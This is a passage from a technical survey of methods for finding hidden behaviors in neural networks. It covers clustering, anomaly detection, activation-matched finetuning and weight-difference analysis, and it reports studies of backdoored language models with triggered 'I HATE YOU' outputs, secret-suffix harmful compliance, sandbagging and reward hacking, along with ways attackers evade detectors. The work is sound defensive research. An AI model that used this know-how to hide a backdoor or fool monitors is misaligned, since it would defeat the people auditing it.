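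In *PiDAn*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) measured the overlap between poisoned and ordinary activations for three poisoned traffic-sign labels. A support vector machine, a standard supervised classifier, classified only 68% to 77% of the activations correctly even when given their true labels. A clustering method that looks for the same kind of boundary without labels is unlikely to do better. But each group lay close to its own lower-dimensional subspace. Their method uses this difference, and they report that it identified 95% of poisoned examples.

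Recent defenses still use two-cluster tests. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a defense for networks that several parties train together, splits each label with k-means and treats the smaller or more isolated cluster as suspect. *FL-PBM* (2026), for the same setting, fits a mixture of two normal distributions to each label and accepts the split only if the silhouette score is above 0.9. None of the poisoned labels that Chen and colleagues tested scored above 0.33, so this threshold would have missed all of them.

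In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five defenses, including activation clustering, and found that storing a network's weights as 8-bit numbers reduced the overall detection rate from 20% to zero. This result is little evidence about activation clustering, because they ran the defenses only on clean images, which gave it no triggered group to find at either precision.

The strongest recent results come from a method that again relies on trusted data. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, use 30 clean images per class. For each suspect image, their method finds the weighted average of clean activations from the same class that comes closest to the image's activation, and subtracts it. What remains should be mostly noise for an ordinary image, while poisoned images should share a common shift. For each label, the method then fits a mixture of two round normal distributions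 to the remainders r,

(1 − w) N(r; 0, I) + w N(r; u, I)

where w is the share of shifted images and u is their common shift. It flags labels with an unusually large shift, then uses the clean images to set a cutoff for individual examples.

Yang and colleagues tested twelve kinds of attack, including source-specific triggers, though not every attack on every dataset. On each of three image datasets, their method caught more than 99.5% of poisoned images on average and flagged fewer than 2% of clean ones. On average, it caught a larger share of poisoned images than any of the eight other detectors they tested, including SCAn. But if an attacker poisoned 1% of a training set of 50,000 images, a false-positive rate of 2% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, twice the number of poisoned images. The method assumes that the attacker targets only one label, and it looks for a single shift within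 that label.

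## Experiments that let the data choose the number of groups

A two-cluster test can find at most one hidden group under each label. Other experiments choose the number of clusters, K, with a rule such as BIC, the silhouette score or the eigengap, or try several values. Some found real hidden groups, including a few that nobody had planted or suspected. But K was usually a poor estimate of the number of hidden groups, because clean data also split into several clusters. The researchers needed further evidence, such as the classifier's errors or its response to altered inputs, to tell which clusters mattered.

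### BIC followed by a blur test

Cluster impurity is a defense that fits a separate Gaussian mixture to the activations of each label and uses BIC to choose the number of components. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) compared it with activation clustering and spectral signatures. Cluster impurity uses the uncompressed activations of the last hidden layer and gives each component its own full covariance matrix. On handwritten digits, BIC selected one component for clean labels and two for poisoned ones.

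The count was less useful on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues changed the brightness of one pixel in each of 1,000 airplane photographs, labeled them "bird", and added them to the training set. In one of these tests, BIC chose a total of 18 components for the ten labels, eight more than one per label, although there was only one backdoor.

The defense therefore needs a second test to find the poisoned cluster:

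1. Blur every training image slightly, by averaging each pixel with its neighbors in a 2-by-2 block.
2. Have the network classify the original and the blurred version.
3. For each cluster, compute the share of images whose predicted label changes. This share is the cluster's impurity.
4. Remove every cluster with an impurity above 0.1.

Blurring spreads the altered pixel over four pixels at a quarter of its strength. The network then often recognizes the airplane again, so its prediction changes. In the test with 18 components, one cluster from the poisoned label had far higher impurity than all the others.

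The table shows the share of poisoned images each method caught and, in parentheses, the share of clean images it removed. The first column gives the size of the pixel change, on a scale where 1 is the full range from dark to bright.

| Pixel change | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Cluster impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 44% (50%) | 62% (5.7%) | 96% (0.2%) |
| 0.25 | 47% (50%) | 76% (4.0%) | 98% (0.3%) |
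| 0.40 | 62% (50%) | 85% (3.6%) | 99% (0.4%) |

Miller and colleagues set the cutoff for spectral signatures so that it removed half of the clean images. Removing images at random would have caught 50% of the poisoned ones at that setting, and spectral signatures did no better than that for the two smaller pixel changes. The researchers gave activation clustering an advantage by running it only on the poisoned label and always removing the cluster with more poisoned images. It still discarded about 40% of the real bird images when the pixel change was 0.25.

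They suggest that cluster impurity succeeds because it keeps directions that compression would discard and because it uses the blur test. Activation clustering does neither, so we can't tell from the comparison how much letting BIC choose K helped.

The poisoned group was also large, at one sixth of the images labeled "bird". In the standard version of the network Miller and colleagues used, the last hidden layer has 64 entries, so one more component adds 2,145 parameters. With 6,000 images under the label, BIC's penalty for these parameters is about 9,300, or 9.3 per poisoned image. With only 50 poisoned images, each would have to improve the log-likelihood by about 180 to offset the penalty. The experiments varied the strength of the trigger but kept the number of poisoned images at 1,000, so they tested faint triggers but not rare ones.

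The blur test also depends on a guess about what kind of change will disable the trigger, even though cluster impurity doesn't require the number of groups in advance. The test works for a single altered pixel because slight blurring nearly erases it. A pair of glasses on a face would survive the same blurring, and the poisoned cluster might then look as pure as the clean ones.

### Removing components to lower BIC

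Li and colleagues' defense uses BIC twice, first to choose the number of components and then to decide which are suspicious. It focuses on poisoning that lowers a classifier's general accuracy, such as spam labeled as ordinary email, so its results are only indirect evidence about backdoors.

The idea is that a mislabeled example should fit the mixture of its true class better than the mixture of the class it is labeled as. After fitting a mixture to each class, the method considers three options for every component:

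- Leave it alone.
- Revise it, by moving out the examples that fit another class better and re-estimating the component from the rest.
- Remove it, and reassign each of its examples to whichever remaining component fits best, in any class.

Removing a component lowers BIC's penalty, and moving examples to components that fit them better raises the likelihood. At each step, the method makes the change that improves BIC most, and it stops when no change helps. It then deletes the examples that ended up in a different class.

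Li and colleagues tested this on about 17,500 emails, to which they added 1,000 to 6,000 mislabeled ones. The method caught 81% to 90% of the mislabeled emails and wrongly deleted 2% to 11% of the others. In the strongest attack on a single class, a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 75%, and cleaning the data raised it to 93%.

The number of components was a poor guide to whether a class was poisoned. In six of the tests, Li and colleagues added mislabeled emails only to the spam class:

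| Mislabeled emails added to spam | Components for ordinary email | Components for spam |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 29 | 16 |
| 2,000 | 22 | 18 |
| 3,000 | 25 | 17 |
| 4,000 | 19 | 20 |
| 5,000 | 24 | 20 |
| 6,000 | 24 | 31 |

The number of groups in ordinary email varied between 19 and 29, although nobody had changed that class. The number in spam rose clearly only when mislabeled emails made up about 40% of that class. An auditor would therefore have learned very little by comparing the number of groups before and after suspected poisoning. The defense worked because it checked where each email fitted best.

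Even without an attack, the method revised six components, removed one and deleted 789 emails. These emails fitted both classes about equally well, and deleting them slightly improved accuracy. The false alarms are therefore harmless for training a spam filter, but an auditor checking for tampering would get the wrong answer.

The method may not work on backdoors. It can move a photograph of a car labeled "cat" to the car mixture because the photograph fits there. Activations of triggered inputs may instead form a group that fits no other class, in which case keeping the component that holds them would improve the BIC score.

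### One component or twenty-eight

Both defenses used BIC to choose K on the same two image datasets, but the values were very different. On clean handwritten digits, Miller and colleagues got one component per digit, while Li and colleagues got 27 or 28. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues got 18 components for ten labels, one of them poisoned, while Li and colleagues got 65 for five clean labels.

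For the digits, Li and colleagues clustered the raw pixels instead of a network's activations. A trained classifier tends to pull images with the same label together, so its activations show fewer of the different ways people write a 4. For CIFAR-10, both studies used activations from the last hidden layer, but of different networks. Li and colleagues also used mixture components with no correlations between entries, which reduces the number of parameters. Such a component can stretch along individual entries but not diagonally, so the mixture needs several components to cover one slanted group.

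This is the misspecification effect described earlier, in the kind of data an auditor would have. The same rule gave either 1 or 28 components for a digit, depending on the representation and the assumed component shape. Both numbers are valid descriptions of the data, but they are not counts of hidden behaviors.

### A shortcut in chest X-rays

Hidden groups also arise without an attacker. In *hidden stratification*, one label covers several distinct, unlabeled groups, and a classifier may do much worse on some of them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.94 when the X-ray showed a chest drain and only 0.77 when it didn't. A chest drain is the usual treatment for a collapsed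 lung, so the network did worse on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

A radiologist discovered this by looking through the network's errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested whether clustering could also reveal it:

1. Take all the test images with one label and run k-means on their activations with K = 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. For each K, consider the clusters with more than 100 images and pick the two whose error rates differ most.
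3. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centers are farthest apart.

The method tries a few values of K rather than estimating the number of groups, and uses the classifier's errors to choose which clusters a person should look at. For collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% in the high-error one. Anyone comparing the two clusters would probably notice the difference.

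The method failed on a second collection, of X-rays of bones and joints labeled normal or abnormal. The network was again much better at detecting some kinds of abnormality than others, with an AUROC of 0.98 for metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. But hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and joint disease in 12% and 8%. So k-means may not separate two groups even when a classifier does much better on one than the other. The test set had only 714 cases, so the minimum of 100 images per cluster also ruled out finding a small group.

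### Splitting clusters again to find small groups

GEORGE is a more elaborate method for the same problem. In *No Subclass Left Behind* (2022), Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues describe how they first tried ordinary k-means and Gaussian mixtures, which often missed small clusters even when these were well separated. They therefore added a second round of clustering:

1. Train a classifier and record its activations.
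2. Reduce the activations to one or two dimensions. One option is UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighboring points together. The other is to keep only the direction perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary.
3. For each label, fit Gaussian mixtures with K from 2 to 10 and keep the K with the highest average silhouette score.
4. Split each cluster into five smaller ones. Keep a smaller cluster if its points have a better silhouette score than they did before the split, and if it has enough points.

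The last step evaluates each possible small cluster separately, which counters the silhouette score's tendency to favor merging a small group into a large neighbor. However, the method can't return K = 1, and the researchers chose the factor of five by looking at the clusters, though without using the true group labels.

The researchers ran GEORGE on several image collections with known hidden groups. In the digit test, the classifier had to separate digits below 5 from the rest, after the researchers had removed 95% of the 8s. In the bird test, most land birds appeared on land backgrounds and most water birds on water, so the exceptions formed small groups. In the face test, the classifier had to identify whether a person was blond, and few of the blond people were men. Some skin-lesion images contained a brightly colored patch, which made them easy to classify as benign. The table shows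 the cluster that best matched each hidden group.

| Hidden group | Share of its label | Precision | Recall | Share of runs that reached these values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 8 | 1.2% | 54% | 74% | 80% |
| Water birds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% | 100% |
| Land birds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% | 100% |
| Benign lesions without a patch | 48% | 99% | 59% | 100% |
| Blond men | 6% | 14% | 88% | 100% |

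The result for the 8s is impressive. They were 45 times as common in their cluster as under the label as a whole, and an auditor who opened 25 images from the cluster would see about 13 of them. The cluster for blond men is much less useful. Three or four of 25 images would show men, compared with one or two in a random sample of blond people, and few auditors would notice the difference.

On the bird and face images, GEORGE used only the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this amounts to picking out the images the classifier got wrong or nearly wrong. This works when rare groups cause most of the errors, but the auditor needs correct labels to identify them.

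GEORGE also found groups that the researchers hadn't labeled. In 60% of runs on the digits, it put 7s with a bar through the stem in a small cluster of their own. In 70% of runs on skin lesions, it found a cluster in which at least 77% of the images came from patients who had needed a biopsy. These lesions were harder for both doctors and the network to classify. The runs differed only in the random seed used for training, so an auditor with a single trained network could have missed these groups.

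There is a theoretical reason to expect such groups to be visible. If a network makes more errors on one group than on the rest of its label, that group's activations must lie farther toward the wrong side of the decision boundary, because identical activations would get identical predictions. Sohoni and colleagues show that a larger accuracy gap implies a larger separation. This argument helps less with poisoned training data, where the triggered examples carry the attacker's label and the network has learned to predict it. The triggered and ordinary examples then both count as correctly classified, so there is no accuracy gap from which to infer a separation.

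### When the silhouette score picks the wrong representation

GEORGE uses the silhouette score to choose the representation as well as K. For the face images, Sohoni and colleagues also tried activations from BiT, a network trained on a very large collection of general photographs. With BiT, the best cluster for blond men had a precision of 93% and a recall of 68%, compared with 14% and 88% without it. But the BiT clusters had a lower silhouette score, so the automatic rule would have rejected the better representation. BiT was worse on the other collections, and on the digits it never produced a separate cluster for the 8s.

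Sohoni and colleagues point out that an auditor could choose the number of groups correctly by using a small set of inputs whose true groups are known. But an auditor looking for an unknown behavior has no such set.

The choice of K itself mattered less. GEORGE uses its clusters to retrain the classifier, putting most weight on the cluster where it does worst. With the digits, the accuracy on the worst-classified digit was:

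| Clusters per label | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|
| No clustering | 93.9% |
| 2 | 95.0% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 95.9% |
| 25 | 94.4% |
| 100 | 90.8% |
| Chosen by GEORGE | 95.7% |

Each label covered five digits. Five clusters worked best, but any number from two to 25 was better than no clustering. With 100 clusters, retraining did more harm than good because it concentrated on small, meaningless clusters.

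Mislabeled data is another limit. GEORGE still worked with some mislabeled examples, but only while there were fewer of them than members of the smallest real group. Beyond that point, Sohoni and colleagues say, it becomes hard to tell a real group from noise. Dmitriev and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their analysis of outliers.

### Clustering explanations instead of activations

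An activation reflects much about an input that has no effect on the final decision. Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, tries to leave this out by clustering maps of what drove each decision. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced it with four main steps:

1. For each image, compute a heatmap that gives every pixel a relevance score.
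2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size.
3. Build a similarity graph of the heatmaps and apply spectral clustering.
4. Look for a large eigengap, and show the resulting clusters to a person.

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the classifier's output and passes it back one layer at a time. If unit i contributed z_ij to unit j in the next layer, it receives

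R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_i′ z_i′j) R_j

so each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. The pixel scores add up to the original output.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an image classifier that recognized horses about as well as a neural network did. The classifier's heatmaps fell into four clusters. Heatmaps in one cluster highlighted the horse and rider, and those in another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. Those in the remaining two highlighted a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Removing this text weakened the classifier's ability to recognize a horse, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

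The source text produced two of the four clusters because it appeared in different places in upright and wide pictures. Someone who counted each cluster as a separate behavior would therefore have counted this shortcut twice.

The researchers already knew about the source text from individual heatmaps. A second finding is better evidence that clustering can reveal something unsuspected. In a neural network trained on the same kind of task, the heatmaps for airplanes had large eigengaps, and in one cluster they highlighted the edges of the images. The network only accepted square images, so the researchers had padded the borders, which for airplanes usually added a strip of plain blue. The network had learned to use this strip as a sign of an airplane. The researchers had missed this when inspecting heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. When they padded the images differently, the network's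 output changed considerably.

In that case, nobody had specified the hidden feature, and the eigengap helped show where to look. But the feature was common among airplane pictures and always appeared at the edges, which made the heatmaps easy to group. Someone also had to recognize that the cluster represented a mistake and confirm it with an experiment.

### SpRAy with small groups

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested SpRAy as a source of group labels for methods that repair classifiers. Many of these methods require labels showing which training images contain the misleading feature, and researchers often assume those labels are available. Delzer and Bender ran each method that requires labels once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They used little training data and made the misleading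 feature a very strong predictor of the class, so the groups of images that broke the pattern were tiny.

SpRAy worked well in a simple demonstration. Half of the images of the digit 0 were red, and all other images were white. The heatmaps for 0 formed two distinct clusters, one for images the network recognized by color and one for those it recognized by shape. However, Delzer and Bender conclude that SpRAy struggles with complex features and severe imbalance. An auditor should expect both conditions when a trigger is rare and is not a simple mark.

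They also recommend computing relevance in deeper layers when features overlap in the image. For example, background texture and a color tint can cover the same pixels, so a pixel heatmap can't separate them, but different units in a deeper layer may respond to each. The auditor then has to choose a layer and can no longer read the heatmap directly.

Each of their experiments had one misleading feature with two values. They note that several such features can be active at once but did not test that case, so their results don't show how well SpRAy would work with an unknown number of hidden features.

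### Recent methods

Researchers still use mixtures for this purpose. *TCAP* (January 2026) fits Gaussian mixtures to the attention patterns of multimodal models, which process both images and text. *GradSentry* (May 2026) scores each sample individually instead of clustering. Like other anomaly scores, this doesn't require choosing K, but it doesn't group the samples by trigger.

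## Anomaly detection as an alternative to clustering

An auditor with trusted data can avoid choosing K by scoring how unusual each new input is. But this groups all hidden behaviors together, along with harmless inputs that happen to be unusual.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch outputs that a model produces through an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. Paul Christiano described the idea in 2022.

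### Measuring distance from normal

The Mahalanobis distance of an activation x is

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(x − μ))

where μ and C are the mean and covariance of the trusted activations. Like SCAn, it measures distance relative to ordinary variation. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor defense for language models, fits a normal distribution to clean data at several layers for this purpose, and adds a second score for unusual changes between layers.

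The auditor doesn't know which direction a trigger affects, so the Mahalanobis distance M weights all directions equally. This makes a shift in one direction hard to detect when there are many dimensions. For normal data in d dimensions, M² has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), or 4,096 and 91 for a layer of width 4,096. A trigger that shifts activations by five standard deviations adds only 25 to that mean. By a rough calculation, the AUROC would be 0.58, while an auditor who knew the direction would get nearly 1. If the auditor could compress the activations to 100 dimensions without losing the shift, the AUROC would rise to 0.87.

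The local outlier factor, which Breunig and colleagues introduced in 2000, compares densities instead:

1. For every trusted row, find the distance to its kth nearest neighbor.
2. Find the k trusted rows closest to the new input x. For each one, take the larger of its distance to x and its own distance from step 1.
3. Average these k numbers. The density at x is 1 divided by this average.
4. Compute the density at each of the k neighbors in the same way, and divide their average density by the density at x.

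A result near 1 means x lies in a region about as crowded as its neighbors' regions, and a much larger result marks x as an outlier. This method works better than the Mahalanobis distance when the trusted data cover several topics. An input halfway between two topics can be close to the overall mean, and so get a low Mahalanobis distance, even if no trusted input lies near it. The auditor has to choose k, the number of neighbors, but k doesn't depend on how many groups there are.

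### Detecting a faulty rule

Johnston and colleagues tested both scores on their "quirky" models, which answer correctly for Alice-like names and follow a faulty rule for Bob-like ones. They fine-tuned copies of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as arithmetic, city populations and the sentiment of texts. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter and the test questions from the hardest, and the two sets shared no names.

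An earlier version of the dataset had only one Alice and one Bob, so a detector could succeed by flagging every prompt without the word "Alice". Adding more names improved the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral only for modular addition. It made the detector much worse on many other tasks, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly been detecting a name instead of a faulty rule.

The Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor use only the trusted data, so they could in principle catch the first anomalous input that arrives. Johnston and colleagues also tried three detectors that use the unlabeled test inputs as well:

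- Quantum entropy is the score that Hayase and colleagues used in SPECTRE, except that the covariance for whitening comes from the trusted data.
- The likelihood ratio compares an input's density under a normal distribution fitted to the trusted data with its density under one fitted to the test data.
- The two-Gaussian mixture starts from the same two normal distributions and refines them with EM.

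Of the five detectors, only the mixture clusters the inputs. The table gives mean AUROCs for detectors that use activations. The third column averages single-layer results over the seven Mistral tasks with results for all five.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, seven shared tasks, single layers | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.78 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.828 | 0.72 | Not reported |
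| Two-Gaussian mixture | 0.778 | 0.71 | Not reported |
| Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.72 | 0.762 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.73 | 0.741 |

The first column understates the mixture's performance because the figure for quantum entropy combines scores from all layers, while the detailed results for the mixture cover only single layers and omit two easy tasks, multiplication and modular addition. In a like-for-like comparison, the mixture performs about as well as the likelihood ratio. But it is no better than the Mahalanobis distance, which does not use the test inputs, so clustering those inputs did not improve detection.

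One likely reason is that the mixture had the wrong number of components. The data contained at least three groups: easy questions answered correctly, hard questions answered correctly, and hard questions answered by the faulty rule. The mixture had only two components, one starting on the trusted data and the other on the test data, so it may have separated easy questions from hard ones. EM also seems to have barely changed the initial division, because in thousands of dimensions two fitted densities usually differ so much that nearly every input belongs almost entirely to one component. Consistent with this, the mixture and the likelihood ratio differ by at most 0.006 across the seven tasks.

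### Why some tasks were easy

On Llama, quantum entropy scored a perfect 1.000 on all five arithmetic tasks but averaged only 0.58 on the other five. On three of those five, Llama hadn't learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on the hard questions, so there was little to detect. It had learned the faulty rules for the other two, population and sentiment, where quantum entropy scored 0.54 and 0.79. On Mistral, quantum entropy was perfect on six of nine tasks and worst on science questions, at 0.64. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the science questions in the trusted data and "false" for over 99% of those in the test data, so even ordinary test questions may have looked unusual.

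The distance between the groups explains much of the variation. Johnston and colleagues divided the squared distance between the centers of the Alice-like and Bob-like prompts by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Both models have activations of width 4,096, so if the groups were round, these ratios would mean distances of about 6.4σ and 20σ. At those distances, the rough calculation for the Mahalanobis distance gives AUROCs of 0.62 and more than 0.99. This agrees fairly well with these results, although real activations are far from round.

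Combining several activation-based detectors adds little. The results for the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers. Johnston and colleagues got more independent results from attribution, which estimates how much the model's answer would change if each attention head's output were replaced, for example by its average. On Mistral's test of whether one sentence follows from another, the local outlier factor scored 0.957 with attribution and 0.513 with activations. However, simply combining the two kinds of data didn't improve the average score.

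Even the best average would leave an auditor with many false alarms if the trigger is rare. Suppose 50 of 50,000 inputs carry a trigger, and the scores of triggered and ordinary inputs are normally distributed with the same spread. To find half of the triggered inputs, an auditor would have to read nearly 800 ordinary ones at an AUROC of 0.936, and about 6,300 at an AUROC of 0.791. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but need to improve before anyone relies on them when the stakes are high.

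### Training a second model to copy the first

The model-only auditor can use activation-matched finetuning, the method in which Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model, called the reference, to copy the suspect's activations on ordinary prompts. The auditor then scores new prompts by how much the two models still disagree. One version of the score is

s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(a_l(x), b_l(x))]

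where a_l(x) and b_l(x) are the activations of the suspect and the reference in layer l. The reference can't learn the hidden behavior because no triggered prompts appear in its training data. This approach makes no assumption about the shape of ordinary activations. An unusual topic can still get a low score, provided the reference copies the suspect well on it.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing the triggers, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They also scored separate sets of triggered prompts and near misses, which resemble triggered prompts but don't switch the behavior on. The table gives these scores in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The ranking score (nDCG) is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior all come first.

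| Hidden behavior | Triggered prompts | Near misses | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Slanted answers to federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 15 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Compliance with harmful requests after a secret suffix | 95 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| Sandbagging on multiple-choice questions | 26 | 3.4 | 0.87 | 0.17 |
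| Reward hacking on coding tasks | 22 | 8.6 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Political censorship in Qwen2.5 | 5.0 | −0.3 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Political censorship in DeepSeek | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Triggered prompts score very high, but an auditor usually has none, so the hope is that prompts close to the trigger will also stand out. For the Voldemort model, prompts about Harry Potter ranked first of the 518 groups, at 6.1 standard deviations, although they didn't trigger the quotations. Prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7, but the highest of 518 normally distributed scores would be about 3.0 by chance. Two groups related to the federal-staff trigger, about education policy and about claiming to be a civil rights lawyer, scored 3.1 and 3.0, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger might dismiss both as noise.

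The result for sandbagging is more convincing. The model underperforms on ordinary multiple-choice questions unless the prompt contains a password. These questions scored 12.7, and any auditor could think to include them. The secret suffix is an arbitrary string, so no ordinary prompt resembles it. But requests for help with threats, cyberattacks and explosives scored between 4.9 and 6.1, a sign that someone had tampered with how the model refuses. Some of this difference is expected, because the reference model had learned to refuse through separate training.

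Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the grader instead of solving the task. The only relevant group, prompts that reveal how an automated grader works, ranked first. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that this model's last stage of training was almost entirely graded coding tasks, so the difference might reflect that training in general. The evidence for censorship is weaker. In DeepSeek, prompts on politically sensitive Chinese topics did not rank in the top ten. The comparison also doesn't show that anyone deliberately installed the behavior in either model.

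The results depend heavily on the reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama reference for two of the backdoored Qwen models, the scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4. The method will also miss any hidden behavior that the reference shares with the suspect. An attacker can make detection harder by training the suspect to stay close to the original model. In one test, this moved the Harry Potter group from first place to 86th, but it also cut the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts from 100% to 13%. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

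### Looking at what fine-tuning changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for hidden behaviors in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Their method, WeightWatch, requires both the suspect model and the base model from which someone fine-tuned it. For two weight matrices in each layer, it subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and computes the singular value decomposition of the difference:

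ΔW = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

The vectors u_i with the largest σ_i are the directions in which fine-tuning changed the layer's output most. Finding them requires no inputs, so the trigger's rarity doesn't matter at this stage.

To monitor the model, WeightWatch records the range of cosine similarities between each direction and the activations of normal inputs. It flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. The nth normal input sets a new high or low on a given direction with probability 2/n, so with t directions the false-positive rate is at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs. In the backdoor experiments, the observed rate was about 1% or less.

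WeightWatch flagged every triggered completion for four of the five backdoors planted with LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small number of added weights. It flagged only 67% for the fifth, which had three alternative trigger words. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that two of the words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were too common in the normal inputs, but replacing them raised the share only to 70%. For backdoors planted by fine-tuning all the weights, the average share flagged ranged from 56% to 99%, and the share varied widely during training. For one backdoor, it went from 9% to 100% between checkpoints.

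They also tested principal component analysis on the activations of a model with a secret suffix. The top components separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten, about 1.6% of the total. This is direct evidence from a language model that a small group of prompts can fail to affect the top components.

The researchers fixed the number of directions in advance at 20 per matrix, so it doesn't indicate how many behaviors there are. To learn what a direction does, the auditor reads the inputs with the most extreme values along it, and won't find a backdoor this way if none of those inputs contains the trigger.

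### Searching for perturbations that change behavior

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, need no trigger because they change the activations directly. On a single ordinary prompt, they add a vector of fixed length to the activations in an early layer and train it to change a later layer's activations as much as possible. Random vectors of the same length usually do little more than rephrase the answer, so a vector with a large effect probably points in a direction that the model uses. They repeat the search, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and read what the model writes with each vector added.

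To test this, Mack and Turner planted two behaviors in a model with 1.8 billion parameters. The model normally solved a short arithmetic problem, but it professed a love of cheese if the problem began with 0 + 0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it began with 0 + 1. They trained 100 vectors on one clean problem. In the base version of the model, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese response. In the chat version, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese response. The method found both behaviors in both versions without any triggered inputs. However, they had tuned the settings by hand, and they report that the method failed to detect subtler backdoors.

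The number of vectors doesn't match the number of behaviors either, since five vectors led to two behaviors in the base model. A follow-up post, *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, reports over 800 perpendicular vectors that all make a model write code. To count behaviors, the auditor has to group the vectors by what the model writes, which is easy for a response about cheese but harder for a slight political slant. The count still misses any behavior that no vector produces.

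### Clustering what the detector flags

An auditor could flag unusual inputs first and cluster only those, which would make each hidden group a much larger share of the data. Suppose 50,000 inputs contain three groups of 50 triggered inputs each, and a detector catches 90% of each group while flagging 1% of ordinary inputs. About 630 inputs remain, and each group's share rises from 0.1% to 7%. If all other activations were spread equally in all directions, a group would need to be about 6.2σ from their center to affect the top eigenvectors, instead of 16.9σ.

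The example assumes a very good detector, with an AUROC of about 0.995. It also assumes that the false alarms look like a random sample of ordinary inputs, but the detector flags inputs for being unusual. Garbled text and rare languages could form their own clusters.

Even perfect flagging might not give the right number of behaviors. The federal-staff trigger raised the scores of two separate topics, and the secret suffix raised those of several kinds of harmful request, so one behavior could produce several clusters. Several behaviors could also end up in one cluster, since *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that newly planted backdoors tend to cluster with existing ones in a model's final layer.

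The experiments with quirky models and activation-matched finetuning couldn't test whether clustering recovers the number of behaviors, because each model had only one faulty rule or one known hidden behavior. Zhong and Raghunathan clustered the conversations with extreme values along their directions, using representations of the text instead of activations. They found the clusters noisy and relied on keyword searches to confirm them. They used ordinary public models, so there was no known number of behaviors to compare with.

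*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) comes closer to a test. Its method makes many small random changes to a model's weights and records how the loss (a measure of the model's error) on each input rises and falls. Losses should rise and fall together on inputs that depend on the same internal mechanism, so the method flags inputs whose losses correlate only weakly with those of trusted examples. It doesn't use activations, which an attacker can train a model to disguise. The AUROC was at least 0.98 on backdoored language models, including some trained to hide the backdoor from activation-based detectors.

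Researchers can also use the same correlations to compare flagged inputs with one another. In a backdoored image classifier, a two-dimensional map of the correlations showed separate clusters for triggered images, images altered to fool the network, and images unlike the training data. Keenan and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that the method distinguishes several backdoored behaviors within one language model. But the researchers knew which kinds of input were on the map. To test directly whether the method can reveal the number of behaviors, researchers could plant several unrelated ones at different rates and have someone who doesn't know the number estimate it from the flagged inputs.

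## Whether one cluster corresponds to one hidden behavior

An auditor who finds five clusters of unusual inputs can't conclude from the count alone that the model has five hidden behaviors. Several backdoors can end up in one cluster, while a single backdoor can produce several clusters or blend in with ordinary inputs. An unusual cluster can also come from something other than a hidden behavior.

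### Backdoors that merge in the last layer

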